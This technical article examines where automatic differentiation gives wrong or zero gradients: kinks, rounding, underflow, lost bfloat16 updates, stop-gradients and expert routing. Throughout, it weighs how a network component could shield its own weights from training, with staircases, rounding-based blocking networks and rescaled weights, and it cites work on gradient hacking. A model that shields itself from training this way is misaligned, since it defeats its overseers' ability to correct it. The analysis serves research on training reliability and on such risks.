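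With minibatches, a separate bias for each neuron is no longer always enough. Suppose a unit computes ReLU6(x + b), where b is its only weight and ReLU6 is ReLU with its output capped at 6. Let the batch contain the inputs 0 and 6, and let b = 0. Raising b increases only the output for input 0, and lowering b decreases only the output for input 6, so the average output has slope ½ in both directions. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU6 to 0 at both kinks, so it computes an average slope of 0.

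Park and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the rule treats all kinks in a layer consistently, for example by always returning the slope from the left. ReLU has only one kink, so it satisfies the condition automatically. For networks with a separate bias for each neuron, or with shared biases as in convolutional layers, autodiff then returns a Clarke element for any batch size, as long as the network does not use max pooling. This result covers several modern image networks, including MobileNet V3 and ConvNeXt.

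For fully connected networks that fail this condition, they offered a test for use during training. Whenever some neuron is at a kink, its layer's inputs for the examples in the batch must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Small changes to the layer's weights can then move each example to either side of its kink separately, whereas in the ReLU6 example b moves both inputs together.

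Park and colleagues applied the test while training networks with hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons on MNIST, and the networks passed at every step. Each activation function had two kinks, and PyTorch returned a derivative of 0 at both. In an average run, a neuron's input fell exactly on a kink 0 times with ReLU6, 9.8 times with HardTanh and 13.8 times with HardSigmoid. The 320 hidden neurons compute 384 million activations over 20 passes through 60,000 images, so 13.8 is about one in 28 million.

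Max pooling produced many more coincidences. Park and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 7,820 steps each. The table gives averages over five runs for the first layer with max pooling. A tie matters here only if the tied values would lead to different gradients for the weights.

| Network | Max operations with a tie | Steps with a tie that matters |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3.2% | 1,435.8 (18%) |
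| VGG11 with batch normalization | 4.1% | 3,668.5 (47%) |
| ResNet18 | 4.2% | 3,904.8 (50%) |

Most ties arose because neighbouring patches of an image were identical. Identical patches give equal values and equal gradients whatever the weights, so it makes no difference which one the software selects. Ties that mattered were rare, but this layer has over a million max operations, so up to half of all steps contained at least one. A theorem that assumes exact arithmetic and a random start suggests there should be none. Even so, a sufficient condition for autodiff to be correct with max pooling held at every step, so it always returned an element of the Clarke subdifferential.

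### Biases in language models

The bias theorems do not cover every current language model. OpenAI's GPT-2 had biases in its linear layers, but Meta's Llama 3 has none, and developers of the strongest closed models generally do not publish such details. The density bound of Lee and colleagues also does not cover attention layers without biases.

The choice of activation function matters more for these models. Kumar notes that recent image and language models mostly use transformers with GELU, which is smooth. Llama 3 also uses a smooth activation function. Smooth functions have no kinks, so autodiff returns their true derivative whether or not the model has biases. Other operations, such as clipping or taking a maximum, can still introduce kinks.

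### Different inputs have different kinks

The location of a kink in weight space usually depends on the training input, which is another reason kinks seldom stop training. For example, if a unit computes relu(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = −2, the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 give wx + b values of −1, 0 and 1. Only the second example is at the kink. Even if autodiff wrongly returns zero for it, the third example still contributes a gradient to w and b. Once an update changes them, the second example is usually no longer at the kink.

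The same reasoning limits how many examples can put a neuron at its kink at once. Suppose a neuron has d incoming weights and a bias. Each training input puts the neuron at its kink only when its weights and bias satisfy a linear equation. If the inputs are in general position (any d + 1 of these equations are linearly independent), then d + 1 equations hold together only when all the weights and the bias are zero. A neuron with any nonzero weight or bias can therefore be at its kink for at most d training inputs. If the data set is much larger than d, most examples are unaffected.

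Real data are not always in general position. In MNIST, some pixels near the corners have value 0 (black) in every image. If a neuron has nonzero weights only for those pixels and its bias is 0, its input is 0 for every image. Autodiff then always returns a derivative of 0 for the bias, although raising the bias would give the neuron a constant output that later layers could use.

Some kinks do not depend on the input. The altered unit from the start, ReLU(w₁x) + 1, is at its kink for every example when w₁ = 0. The same happens in any program that applies ReLU directly to a weight, when that weight is 0. Examples are the identity program and a learned gate relu(s) that scales the output of another component. If s is exactly 0, the gate is closed for the whole data set, and with ReLU′(0) = 0 every example gives a zero gradient through the gate to s, so none can open it.

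Identical copies also tie on every input, so even many training examples do not move them off the kink of max, although their shared value still trains.

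## Kinks and rounding in finite precision

The argument that a random start avoids kinks treats every weight as a real number. A computer instead stores a floating-point number, which for all but the tiniest values has the form

±(1 + i/2ᴹ) × 2ᵉ

where e is a whole number within a fixed range, i runs from 0 to 2ᴹ − 1, and M is the number of binary digits that the format reserves for the fraction. There are 2ᴹ evenly spaced numbers between each power of two and the next, so the gaps double whenever the numbers pass a power of two. The table compares four common formats. The last column gives the chance that two values coincide if each is equally likely to be any stored number from 0.5 up to 1.

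| Format | M | Gap just above 1 | Smallest positive number | Chance of coinciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 7 | 0.0078 | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1 in 128 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 10 | 0.00098 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 1,024 |
| float32 (32 bits) | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1 in 8.4 million |
| float64 (64 bits) | 52 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 1 in 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

For real numbers, the chance in the last column would be zero.

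### A program that is wrong at every stored number

Because the stored numbers form a set of measure zero, the theorems allow autodiff to be wrong at all of them. Lee and colleagues built a program for which it is, with one correction term for every number the computer can store. A simpler version of their idea uses the function zero from above, which always outputs 0 but whose computed derivative is 1 at its kink and 0 elsewhere. Let c₁, …, cₙ be all the stored numbers, and let

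p(x) = x − zero(x − c₁) − zero(x − c₂) − … − zero(x − cₙ)

In exact arithmetic, p(x) equals x for every real x, so its true derivative is 1. But when x is a stored number, exactly one term is at its kink. That term contributes −1 to the computed derivative and the others contribute nothing, so autodiff returns 1 − 1 = 0. If a network used p(w) in place of a weight w, the weight would affect the output as usual, but training would never update it, whatever its value. By rescaling the terms, a programmer could choose a different wrong derivative for every stored number.

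The program's weakness is its size. Protecting a single weight takes about 65,000 terms in 16-bit precision and about 4.3 billion in 32-bit. Protecting a million 16-bit weights this way would take about 65 billion terms, all of which output zero.

The bound that Lee and colleagues proved for ordinary networks without biases relies on the same count. Spoiling every value of a weight takes about as many kinks as there are values, so nobody would accidentally write a program that does this.

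### Why rounded sums land on kinks

The input of a neuron is a sum of products, and rounding makes this sum much more likely to be exactly zero. Suppose the last product and the sum of all the others both lie between 0.5 and 1 in size and have opposite signs. In float32 both are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, so the total is either exactly 0 or at least about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in size. By the last column of the table, the chance of an exact zero is about one in 8.4 million. In practice the terms vary in size, which changes the odds, but Park, Chun and Lee counted one in 28 million for HardSigmoid, which is of a similar order.

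A training run can easily evaluate hundreds of millions of activations, so a network should encounter a few exact zeros in float32 and none in float64.

In *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) observed such an event during training. They trained two copies of a fully connected network, with hidden layers of 2,000 and 128 neurons, on MNIST, using the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. One copy used ReLU′(0) = 0 and the other ReLU′(0) = 1. In exact arithmetic, the two copies' weights would stay identical with probability one. In float32, they stayed identical for 64 steps, but at step 65 the sum of the absolute differences between them jumped from exactly 0 to more than 1.

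The copies first diverged at step 65, when a neuron in the first hidden layer had an input of exactly 0. Accumulated rounding errors would have made them drift apart gradually from the first step. A second run with ReLU′(0) = 0 matched the first throughout, which rules out other sources of randomness. In float64, the two conventions for ReLU′(0) gave the same weights for many epochs.

The zeros that Bertoin and colleagues found come from rounding, and the convention changes the gradient. Bolte and Pauwels had counted different zeros a year earlier, in random, untrained networks. Those zeros would also occur in exact arithmetic and did not affect the gradient.

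To see how common they are, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings of the weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. For each setting, they checked whether the two conventions ever gave different gradients across all of MNIST. The gradients differed for every setting at 16 bits, for 40 per cent of settings at 32 bits and for none at 64 bits. More neurons, more layers or more training examples raised the share of affected settings at 16 and 32 bits but not at 64 bits. Within a given setting, only a small fraction of batches was affected, but in those batches the median difference between the two gradients at 32 bits was 25 times as long as the gradient computed with ReLU′(0) = 0.

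During training, the number of exact zeros was roughly proportional to the number of ReLU evaluations, regardless of the network's depth and width. One would expect this if each evaluation had about the same small chance of hitting the kink.

### Effects on learning

Bertoin and colleagues then tested whether the convention affects what a network learns. They trained VGG11, an image network, on CIFAR-10 ten times for each of several values of ReLU′(0) between −0.4 and 1, using SGD and 32-bit numbers. Test accuracy was highest with values near 0 and fell with values more than 0.1 away from 0. ResNet18 was more sensitive and became almost impossible to train with values above 0.2. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, changing ReLU′(0) from 0 to 1 lowered ResNet50's accuracy from around 75 per cent to 63 per cent in one run and 55 per cent in another.

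Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over the batch, removed the effect for VGG11, and Adam made it much weaker. With ReLU′(0) = 1, VGG11 did as well at 64-bit precision as it had with ReLU′(0) = 0 at 32-bit precision, but at 16-bit precision it could not learn at all.

These accuracy figures are no longer reliable. Bertoin and colleagues published an erratum in 2023. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports that they found the choice of ReLU′(0) matters considerably less for learning than they had first stated.

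They found no weights that stayed untrained in their experiments, but they recorded gradients, losses and accuracies and did not look for such weights. Frameworks use ReLU′(0) = 0. If incorrect zeros at kinks kept important weights from learning, training should improve at 64 bits, where the kinks are hardly ever hit. With ReLU′(0) = 0, however, precision made barely any difference to VGG11's accuracy. A handful of shielded weights among millions would still not show up in that measure.

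There is also little reason to expect harm, because a neuron that lands on its kink through rounding usually does so on a single example and still receives a gradient from the others.

### Max pooling

Identical image patches produce ties, and so does low precision. If two copies of a component each output a bfloat16 number between 0.5 and 1, and all such numbers are equally likely, their outputs tie on about one example in 128 even if the copies are unrelated.

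Boustany compared two rules for handling ties in max pooling. The native rule, which PyTorch uses, sends the whole gradient to the first tied entry. The minimal rule divides it equally among the tied entries. Rounding can make the two rules disagree even when their exact derivatives are equal. For a patch of four pixels that all have the value 1.4, multiplied by a weight t, the exact derivative of the maximum with respect to t is 1.4 under either rule. In float32, the computed derivatives differ by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ because the minimal rule rounds while adding four quarters of 1.4.

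Boustany therefore had to separate real disagreements from rounding noise. On LeNet-5, a small image network with random weights, fed batches from MNIST, the two rules gave different gradients every time. About 98.8 per cent of the differences were near the limit of 32-bit precision. The rest were much larger, mostly around 10⁻³. Boustany then set a threshold for each precision. At 32 and 64 bits, the threshold was the largest difference that arises when a graphics processor repeats the same computation but adds the terms in a different order.

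The table shows how often the differences exceeded the threshold in VGG11 on CIFAR-10, next to the corresponding figures for ReLU. Each row is based on 1,000 random weight settings.

| Measurement | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertoin and colleagues: settings where the rule for ReLU matters | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Boustany: settings where the rule for max pooling matters | 100% | 100% | 0% |
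| Boustany: batches affected by the rule for max pooling | 100% | 47% | 0% |

The rows are only loosely comparable because the networks and data sets differ. The zeros in the last column also depend on the threshold. Ties between identical patches persist at 64 bits, but they change the gradient only by rounding errors below the threshold.

For the training experiments, Boustany mixed the two rules by a factor β:

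(1 − β) × native + β × minimal

With β = 0 this is the native rule, and with β = 1 it is the minimal one. Larger values can give derivatives far outside the Clarke subdifferential. When four entries tie and β = 100, for example, the first receives a derivative of −74 and each of the others 25. VGG11 nevertheless trained stably at 16 bits with β equal to 0, 1, 10 or 100, and its gradients exploded only when β was above 1,000. Seven copies of VGG11 that differed only in β were also trained at 32 bits for 200 epochs. Their final accuracies were similar for all values up to 1,000 but dropped at 10,000.

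Boustany did not report any weights that stayed untrained either, and the mixed rule makes it unlikely that there were many. For every β, the derivatives of the tied entries add up to 1 (in the example, −74 + 3 × 25 = 1), which prevents a tie from shielding all the tied inputs. The experiments varied how the gradient was divided but never removed it. A faulty rule that passes no gradient to any tied input would be a harsher test, and its effects would be much easier to notice at 16 bits than at 32.

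### Networks with arbitrary computed gradients

The errors described so far all occur at kinks, so a network with smooth activation functions would avoid them. But even in smooth networks, rounding can produce a computed gradient that doesn't match the function. Park, Park and Hwang proved in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (May 2026) that a network can have almost any outputs together with almost any computed gradients in floating-point arithmetic.

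Their theorem concerns the gradient with respect to the network's inputs. It allows any table of outputs and gradients, with one of each for every storable input in a very wide range, as long as the gradient is zero wherever the gradient passed back from the loss is zero. For any depth of seven layers or more, some network produces exactly these outputs, and autodiff returns exactly these gradients for it. The activation function can be ReLU, GELU, ELU, Swish, sigmoid or tanh. The theorem covers float32, float64 and bfloat16, and a version with more layers covers 8-bit formats.

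In exact arithmetic, a smooth network's output cannot differ between two inputs if autodiff returns a zero slope everywhere between them. The true slope must be nonzero somewhere in between, and autodiff returns the true slope. In floating-point arithmetic, the network has values only at finitely many inputs, with none between neighbouring ones. The forward and backward passes are then separate sequences of rounded operations, and the chain rule no longer guarantees that their results are consistent.

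In the first theorem, the network depends on the gradient that arrives from the loss, so it might stop working if the loss changed. A second theorem removes this dependence with a single network that returns the chosen gradient for almost any incoming one, provided that reversing the sign of the incoming gradient reverses the sign of the result. The theorem requires at least 567 layers for float32 and 535 for bfloat16.

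A gradient of zero for every input satisfies the conditions of both theorems. If a component's only path to the loss runs through a network with this gradient, the component receives no gradient and all of its weights are shielded, even though the network's output varies with what the component computes. Gao had already listed a trick with rounding errors in 2021 among the ways to pass values forward but not gradients back. The theorems prove that such networks exist for the activation functions that developers use. Changing the derivative at a kink would not prevent the shielding, because the zeros come from rounding.

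Park, Park and Hwang describe the possibility as useful for hiding information from attackers who exploit gradients, and they confirmed with a ReLU implementation that their networks behave as proved. But they prove only that suitable weights exist, which gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find them. The networks in the proof also grow with the number of possible inputs, and two 32-bit inputs already have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

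The theorem also does not cover the gradients of the blocking network's own weights. A network usually ends by adding a bias to its output, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that bias equals the incoming gradient. Unless that gradient is zero, the bias starts to change at the first step, and other weights in the blocking network may change too. The theorem does not guarantee that the upstream gradient stays zero after these changes. To last through training, the blocking network would itself need protection, a problem Gao's group had met in its own designs.

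### Gradients too small to store

Rounding can produce incorrect zeros in ordinary networks when gradients are very small. The backward pass multiplies many factors, and if a product is less than half the smallest positive number in the format, it rounds to zero, which is called underflow.

Suppose that backpropagation in float16 starts with a derivative of 0.002 from the loss, and that two operations on the way to a weight each multiply it by 0.002. The first product is 4 × 10⁻⁶, which float16 can store. The second is 8 × 10⁻⁹, which float16 rounds to 0 because it is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The weight therefore receives a gradient of 0, even though the true gradient is nonzero and the network is far from any kink.

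Underflow matters little with plain SGD, since such a tiny gradient would hardly move the weight anyway. It can matter more with Adam, which rescales each weight's step. If the true gradient stayed at 8 × 10⁻⁹, Adam with its usual settings would take steps of about 0.44 times the learning rate, but if the gradient underflows to zero throughout, the steps are zero.

The standard remedy, loss scaling, multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass. By the chain rule, every gradient grows by the same factor. If the factor is 1,024, the derivative from the loss in the example becomes 2.048, and the two products become about 0.0041 and 0.0000082, which float16 can store. The software then converts the result to float32 and divides it by 1,024, which recovers 8 × 10⁻⁹.

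The factor must not be too large, because float16 cannot store numbers above 65,504, and a larger gradient becomes infinite. Training software therefore often adjusts the factor as it runs. It skips the step and lowers the factor when an infinite gradient appears, and raises the factor after a long stretch without one. Bfloat16 covers nearly the same range as float32, so it rarely needs loss scaling, but it has only seven bits for the fraction, which causes a different problem.

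### Updates too small to change a weight

Rounding can keep a weight from changing even when its gradient is correct and large. Suppose a weight w is stored in bfloat16 as 0.75 and the loss is ½(w − 2)². The gradient is −1.25, so with a learning rate of 0.001, the update should raise w to 0.75125. But the next bfloat16 number after 0.75 is 0.75390625, and 0.75125 is closer to 0.75, so the result is rounded back to 0.75. The same thing happens at every later step, and w never changes.

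Doubling the learning rate to 0.002 makes the weight move, but it still doesn't reach its target. The first update gives 0.7525, which rounds up to 0.75390625. The weight then climbs by one gap per step and reaches 1 after 64 steps. Above 1 the gaps are twice as wide and the updates have shrunk to 0.002, which is less than half a gap, so rounding cancels them. The weight stays at 1, where the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is −1.

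A component whose weights are all in this state is shielded even though autodiff returns a correct, nonzero gradient, so neither of the two kinds of zero gradient is involved. The update is lost to rounding when the optimizer adds it to the weight, so inspecting the gradients alone would not reveal the shielding.

Even weight decay may not shrink such a component. AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1 would shrink each weight by one part in 100,000 per step. In bfloat16, rounding removes any change smaller than about one part in 512, including this one.

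Rounding protects large weights more than small ones, because the gaps between representable numbers grow with the size of the weight. One could try to exploit this in a unit v · relu(ux) by multiplying u by 100 and dividing v by 100, which leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for u is then 100 times smaller and the gaps around u are roughly 100 times wider, so SGD will hardly ever change u. But the gradient for v is 100 times larger and the gaps around v are roughly 100 times narrower, so rounding protects v less than before.

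Two common techniques prevent the loss of small updates. With *32-bit master weights*, the optimizer keeps a float32 copy of every weight and adds the updates to it, and the network computes with a bfloat16 version of that copy. In the example with a learning rate of 0.001, the master weight goes from 0.75 to 0.75125 and then to 0.7525, which rounds to 0.75390625 in bfloat16, so the second step changes the weight that the network uses. Small updates in the same direction add up until they take effect, and w eventually reaches 2. The extra copy takes up four bytes per weight.

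*Stochastic rounding* works without a second copy. The computer rounds up or down at random, rather than always to the nearest number, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The value 0.75125 lies 32 per cent of the way from 0.75 to 0.75390625, so the computer rounds it up with probability 0.32 and down otherwise. The weight then moves after about three steps on average, but the random rounding adds some noise.

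Without these techniques, training can lose most of its weight updates. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports this effect in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control robots.

### Reinforcement learning and unchanged weights

Lost updates have attracted attention since 2025 because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model's reasoning yet, oddly, leave many of its stored weights exactly as they were. Developers often follow a model's initial training on text with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, or with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

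*The Path Not Taken* (2025) measured the share of weights left unchanged by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where software can check the answers. Earlier work had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a fixed amount. That is unreliable in bfloat16, since the gap between neighbouring numbers depends on their size, so the paper used a test adapted to the format. Reinforcement learning consistently left a much larger share of weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did. It left 36.3 per cent unchanged in one model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on a mixture of mathematics, coding and other problems.

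*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found the same contrast for every reinforcement learning algorithm it examined, although it used a fixed threshold of 0.00001. In both kinds of training, most of the changes were in the middle layers, but only supervised fine-tuning also changed the output layer significantly.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that nearly all weights receive a nonzero gradient, and that the unchanged weights stay the same because their updates are lost to rounding. A bfloat16 weight w changes visibly only if its update is at least about |w|/256, or as little as half that, depending on where w lies between two powers of two. Reinforcement learning uses very low learning rates for stability, typically around 0.000003. An Adam step is usually no larger than about the learning rate, so a single step cannot visibly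 change any weight above roughly 0.0015 in size. Most weights in a language model are larger than that. Raising the learning rate let more of them change.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) summarizes a broader explanation by Zhu and colleagues, in which rounding is one of three causes. Reinforcement learning takes small steps and keeps the model's behaviour close to where it started, the geometry of the pretrained model influences where the changes occur, and rounding then hides changes too small for the number format to represent. *SparseRL-Sync* uses the pattern to reduce communication in large training systems, where one group of computers updates the weights and another generates answers with them. Sending only the changed weights between the two groups cuts the traffic about a hundredfold without losing information.

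How far these weights are shielded depends on whether the system keeps master weights. Take a weight near 0.02, where the gap between bfloat16 numbers is about 0.00012. With steps of 0.000003 and no master copy, rounding to the nearest number erases every update, so the weight never changes, however long training lasts. With a master copy, 21 steps in the same direction move the bfloat16 weight to the next number. It stays the same only if training is short or the updates cancel out. An unchanged weight in a system with master weights is therefore usually one whose updates had no steady direction, and further training can still change it.

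## Derivative rules that are wrong over whole regions

The convention for ReLU′(0) matters only when an input is exactly zero. A rule that is wrong over a whole interval can be much more harmful, because a random initialization can fall inside the interval and the weights can stay there.

Suppose a faulty ReLU always has the correct output, but its derivative rule returns 0 for every input between 0 and 1, where the true derivative is 1. As the input rises from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2, but the faulty derivative integrates to only 1 because the interval from 0 to 1 contributes nothing. (Changing ReLU′(0) alone would leave the integral at 2.) The faulty rule is therefore not a conservative gradient of ReLU. It lacks two of the properties that Bolte and Pauwels proved for conservative gradients, agreement with the true gradient almost everywhere and the integral formula along line segments.

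The convergence theorems no longer apply either. Let the output be ReLU(w) and the loss ½(ReLU(w) − 2)². At w = 0.5 the true gradient is −1.5, but the faulty rule returns 0, so w never moves. If w is initialized uniformly between 0 and 2, half of all runs get stuck.

### Staircases

A discontinuous operation can violate the integral formula even when its derivative is correct wherever one exists. For example, rounding a number down to a multiple of 0.01 changes it by less than 0.01, so the output keeps nearly all the information in the input. But the rounding function is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives 0, although the function rises by 1 at its jumps. Conservative gradients therefore do not cover step functions like this one.

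If a component affects the loss only through a staircase, it receives a gradient of zero. This gradient is correct, since a small enough change in the component's output doesn't change the loss. In *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, Gao considered a staircase with small steps the most obvious way for a network to block gradients itself, but doubted that a network could easily learn one or keep it stable.

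An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so it must approximate a staircase's jumps with steep ramps. Suppose each step is flat for 99 per cent of its width and climbs over the remaining 1 per cent, where the slope must be 100. If the component's outputs are spread evenly, 99 examples in 100 pass back no gradient and the other one passes back 100 times the usual gradient, so the average slope is still 1. Steeper ramps make these bursts rarer and larger without changing the average, so the staircase delays the gradient but does not block it. It could be a better shield with gradient clipping, which shortens unusually long gradients and would weaken the bursts, or in low precision, where a ramp can be so narrow that no stored number falls on it.

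Several common operations are constant except where they jump. *Compression Through Time* (2026) notes that the sign function, which returns −1 or 1, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and none at the jump. Rounding to whole numbers behaves the same way. So does argmax, which returns the position of the largest entry in a list, because that position stays the same until another entry becomes the largest. Max, by contrast, returns the largest value itself, which changes smoothly between ties.

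### Sampled tokens

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. Suppose it picks token A if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p, and token B otherwise. For any fixed random number, the loss jumps at one value of p and has a derivative of zero everywhere else. But if the loss is 1 after A and 3 after B, the average loss is p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, which has slope −2. Averaging the derivatives of the individual losses gives 0 instead of −2 because it misses the jumps. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) gives the general formula for the derivative of the average loss, which depends on the differences in loss between pairs of categories.

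The zero derivative is therefore correct for a single draw but wrong for the average loss, which developers usually want to minimize. Gao's example of training itself creating the barrier is the reinforcement learning of language models, where sampled tokens go back into the model as input.

Standard reinforcement learning avoids this barrier by not differentiating through the token. Instead, it multiplies the loss that follows a token by the derivative of the logarithm of that token's probability. With p = 0.7, token A contributes 1 × 1/0.7 in 70 per cent of draws, and B contributes 3 × (−1/0.3) in the other 30 per cent. The average is 1 − 3 = −2, which is the correct slope. This method does not shield the components that determine p, although their updates are noisy.

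### Stop-gradients and straight-through estimators

Programmers also replace correct derivatives on purpose. A *stop-gradient* returns its input unchanged but passes back a derivative of 0, although the true derivative is 1 everywhere. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) uses separate stop-gradients for different groups of weights, so that a loss term can keep its value but train only the chosen group.

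If every path from a component to the loss passes through a stop-gradient, the component is completely shielded from training, and the zero gradients it receives are incorrect. But a stop-gradient is an instruction in the training program, so a network cannot create one by changing its weights, and anyone who reads the code can see it.

The *straight-through estimator* does the reverse and replaces a correct zero with something else. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, treats a hard threshold as the identity function in the backward pass. A program can do this for rounding with a stop-gradient:

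x + stop-gradient(round(x) − x)

The value of this expression is round(x), but its computed derivative is 1.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) applies the straight-through estimator to weights. The network computes with each weight rounded to −1, 0 or 1, with thresholds at −1/3 and 1/3, while the optimizer stores and updates the unrounded value. Suppose the stored value is 0.30, so the network uses 0, and the loss is ½(T − 1)², where T is the rounded weight. The true derivative of the loss with respect to the stored value is 0, so ordinary gradient descent would never change that value. The straight-through estimator passes back −1 instead. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value rises to 0.40, the rounded weight becomes 1 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.

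It is less obvious why this works in a whole network. The 2013 paper called the estimator biased and noted that its sign is right for a single layer but not necessarily for several. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the substitute is generally not the gradient of any function, so no conservative-gradient theorem covers it. The paper analyses a network with two linear layers, a threshold between them and Gaussian inputs. Each example's gradient for the first layer is zero almost everywhere, but the loss averaged over all inputs has a useful slope, as it does for sampled tokens.

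Yin and colleagues proved that replacing the threshold's derivative with that of ReLU, or of ReLU capped at 1, lowers this average loss at every step if the learning rate is small enough and the first layer's weights stay away from zero. Using the derivative of the identity can make training unstable near certain local minima. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a poor substitute derivative could move a network from a good minimum to a clearly worse one.

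Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, showed that in the special case where the output is saturated and training starts from zero, the identity version's updates are exactly those of stochastic subgradient descent on a convex substitute for the original loss.

A substitute derivative can also be zero over whole regions. For networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, a common substitute is 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. A unit whose input is 1.5 on every example then gets no gradient, just as it would with the true derivative.

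### One routing step

Mixture-of-experts models contain a staircase function that developers usually leave in place. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores every expert for the current token. The software runs only the k highest-scoring experts and averages their outputs, using weights from a softmax over the selected scores (each weight is proportional to the exponential of the score).

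Suppose a layer has four experts that each output one number, with k = 2 and a loss of ½(o − 4.5)², where o is the layer's output. The software does not run experts 3 and 4, so the table shows what they would have output.

| Expert | Score | Output | Weight | Gradient for the output | Gradient for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
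| 3 | −0.2 | (6) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | (0) | none | 0 | 0 |

The layer's output o is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, so the loss is 2 and its derivative with respect to o is −2. The formulas in *Router Drift Control* (2026) then give the remaining gradients. The gradient with respect to a selected expert's output is the expert's weight times −2. The gradient with respect to its score is that product times the expert's output minus o, which for expert 2 is 0.25 × (−2) × (4 − 2.5) = −0.75.

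Expert 3 would have been the better choice. If its score rose just above 0, it would replace expert 2, the layer's output would jump to about 3 and the loss would fall to about 1.13. But the loss's derivative with respect to expert 3's score is zero until that score exceeds expert 2's, so the gradient doesn't reflect this improvement. If the scores could move freely, a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 would raise expert 2's score to 0.075 and widen its lead over expert 3.

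All these zeros are correct because expert 3's weights have no effect on the output for this token. The expert is idle rather than shielded, and *Router Drift Control* notes that it may still receive gradients from other tokens. An expert that is never selected stays unchanged, but it also contributes nothing to the output.

### Experts that are rarely selected

Some experts affect only a few outputs and train only on those. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) writes an expert's gradient as an average over all inputs, each weighted by the router's weight for that expert. If the router selects an expert for one token in a thousand, 999 of every 1,000 terms in that average are therefore zero. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the result as insufficient gradient signals for rarely used experts and gives two standard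 remedies.

One remedy adds a balancing term to the loss, n(f₁P₁ + … + fₙPₙ), multiplied by a small constant. Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it. With four experts, the expression before multiplication by the constant is 1 if the selections and probabilities are evenly divided, and close to 4 if one expert gets nearly all of both. The shares fᵢ are based on counts, so they pass back no gradient, but the probabilities depend smoothly on all the scores. The term can therefore raise the score of an expert that was not selected. If the constant is too large, the term interferes with specialization and hurts the main task.

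The other remedy adds a bias to each expert's score before the selection. The software raises the bias for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones, without using a derivative. In the example, if it raised expert 3's bias by 0.001 per step and nothing else changed, the expert would catch up with expert 2 after 200 steps. The method does not always balance the experts' loads well. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) compared two strengths of the balancing term, each with and without biases. Adding biases drastically increased the imbalance, measured as the largest load divided by the average load, as the number of experts grew.

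Idle experts can start training again. *E = T\*H/(O+B)* (2026) reports 12 "dead" experts in a small image model after 10 epochs and 4 after 80, and credits the balancing term with the recovery. The same table lists 12 of 16 experts as active at epoch 10, so the two counts cannot measure the same thing, and the exact numbers deserve little weight. The mechanism is plausible, since balancing sends tokens to an idle expert, which then trains on them.

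A more direct approach, used in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026), is to sample experts at random according to their scores, as language models sample tokens. This makes the average loss a smooth function of the scores and gives the router an unbiased gradient from a single forward pass. Expert 3 would then sometimes be chosen, and the router could learn that it was useful.

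Low use of an expert is not always a fault. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) found that unconstrained training concentrated inputs on the true number of experts, so most of the others could be removed without losing accuracy, and that balancing penalties spread the inputs out.

### Wrong derivatives in libraries

Stop-gradients and routing are deliberate, but libraries also contain derivative rules that are wrong by mistake. The main search for them is by Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*. Their tool, ∇Fuzz, calls a library's functions with many automatically generated inputs. It computes each gradient in reverse mode and, where the library supports it, in forward mode, and compares the results with a finite difference:

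(f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε

This estimate uses only the function's outputs, so it can expose a wrong formula that both modes share. To avoid false alarms at kinks, the tool discards a point if the outputs or slopes at five random neighbours differ from those at the point itself. With this filter and another for changes of precision, 22.4 per cent of the reported gradient discrepancies were false alarms, compared with 66.7 per cent without either filter.

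| Library | Bugs reported | Confirmed | Confirmed in autodiff | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 80 | 77 | 64 | 19 |
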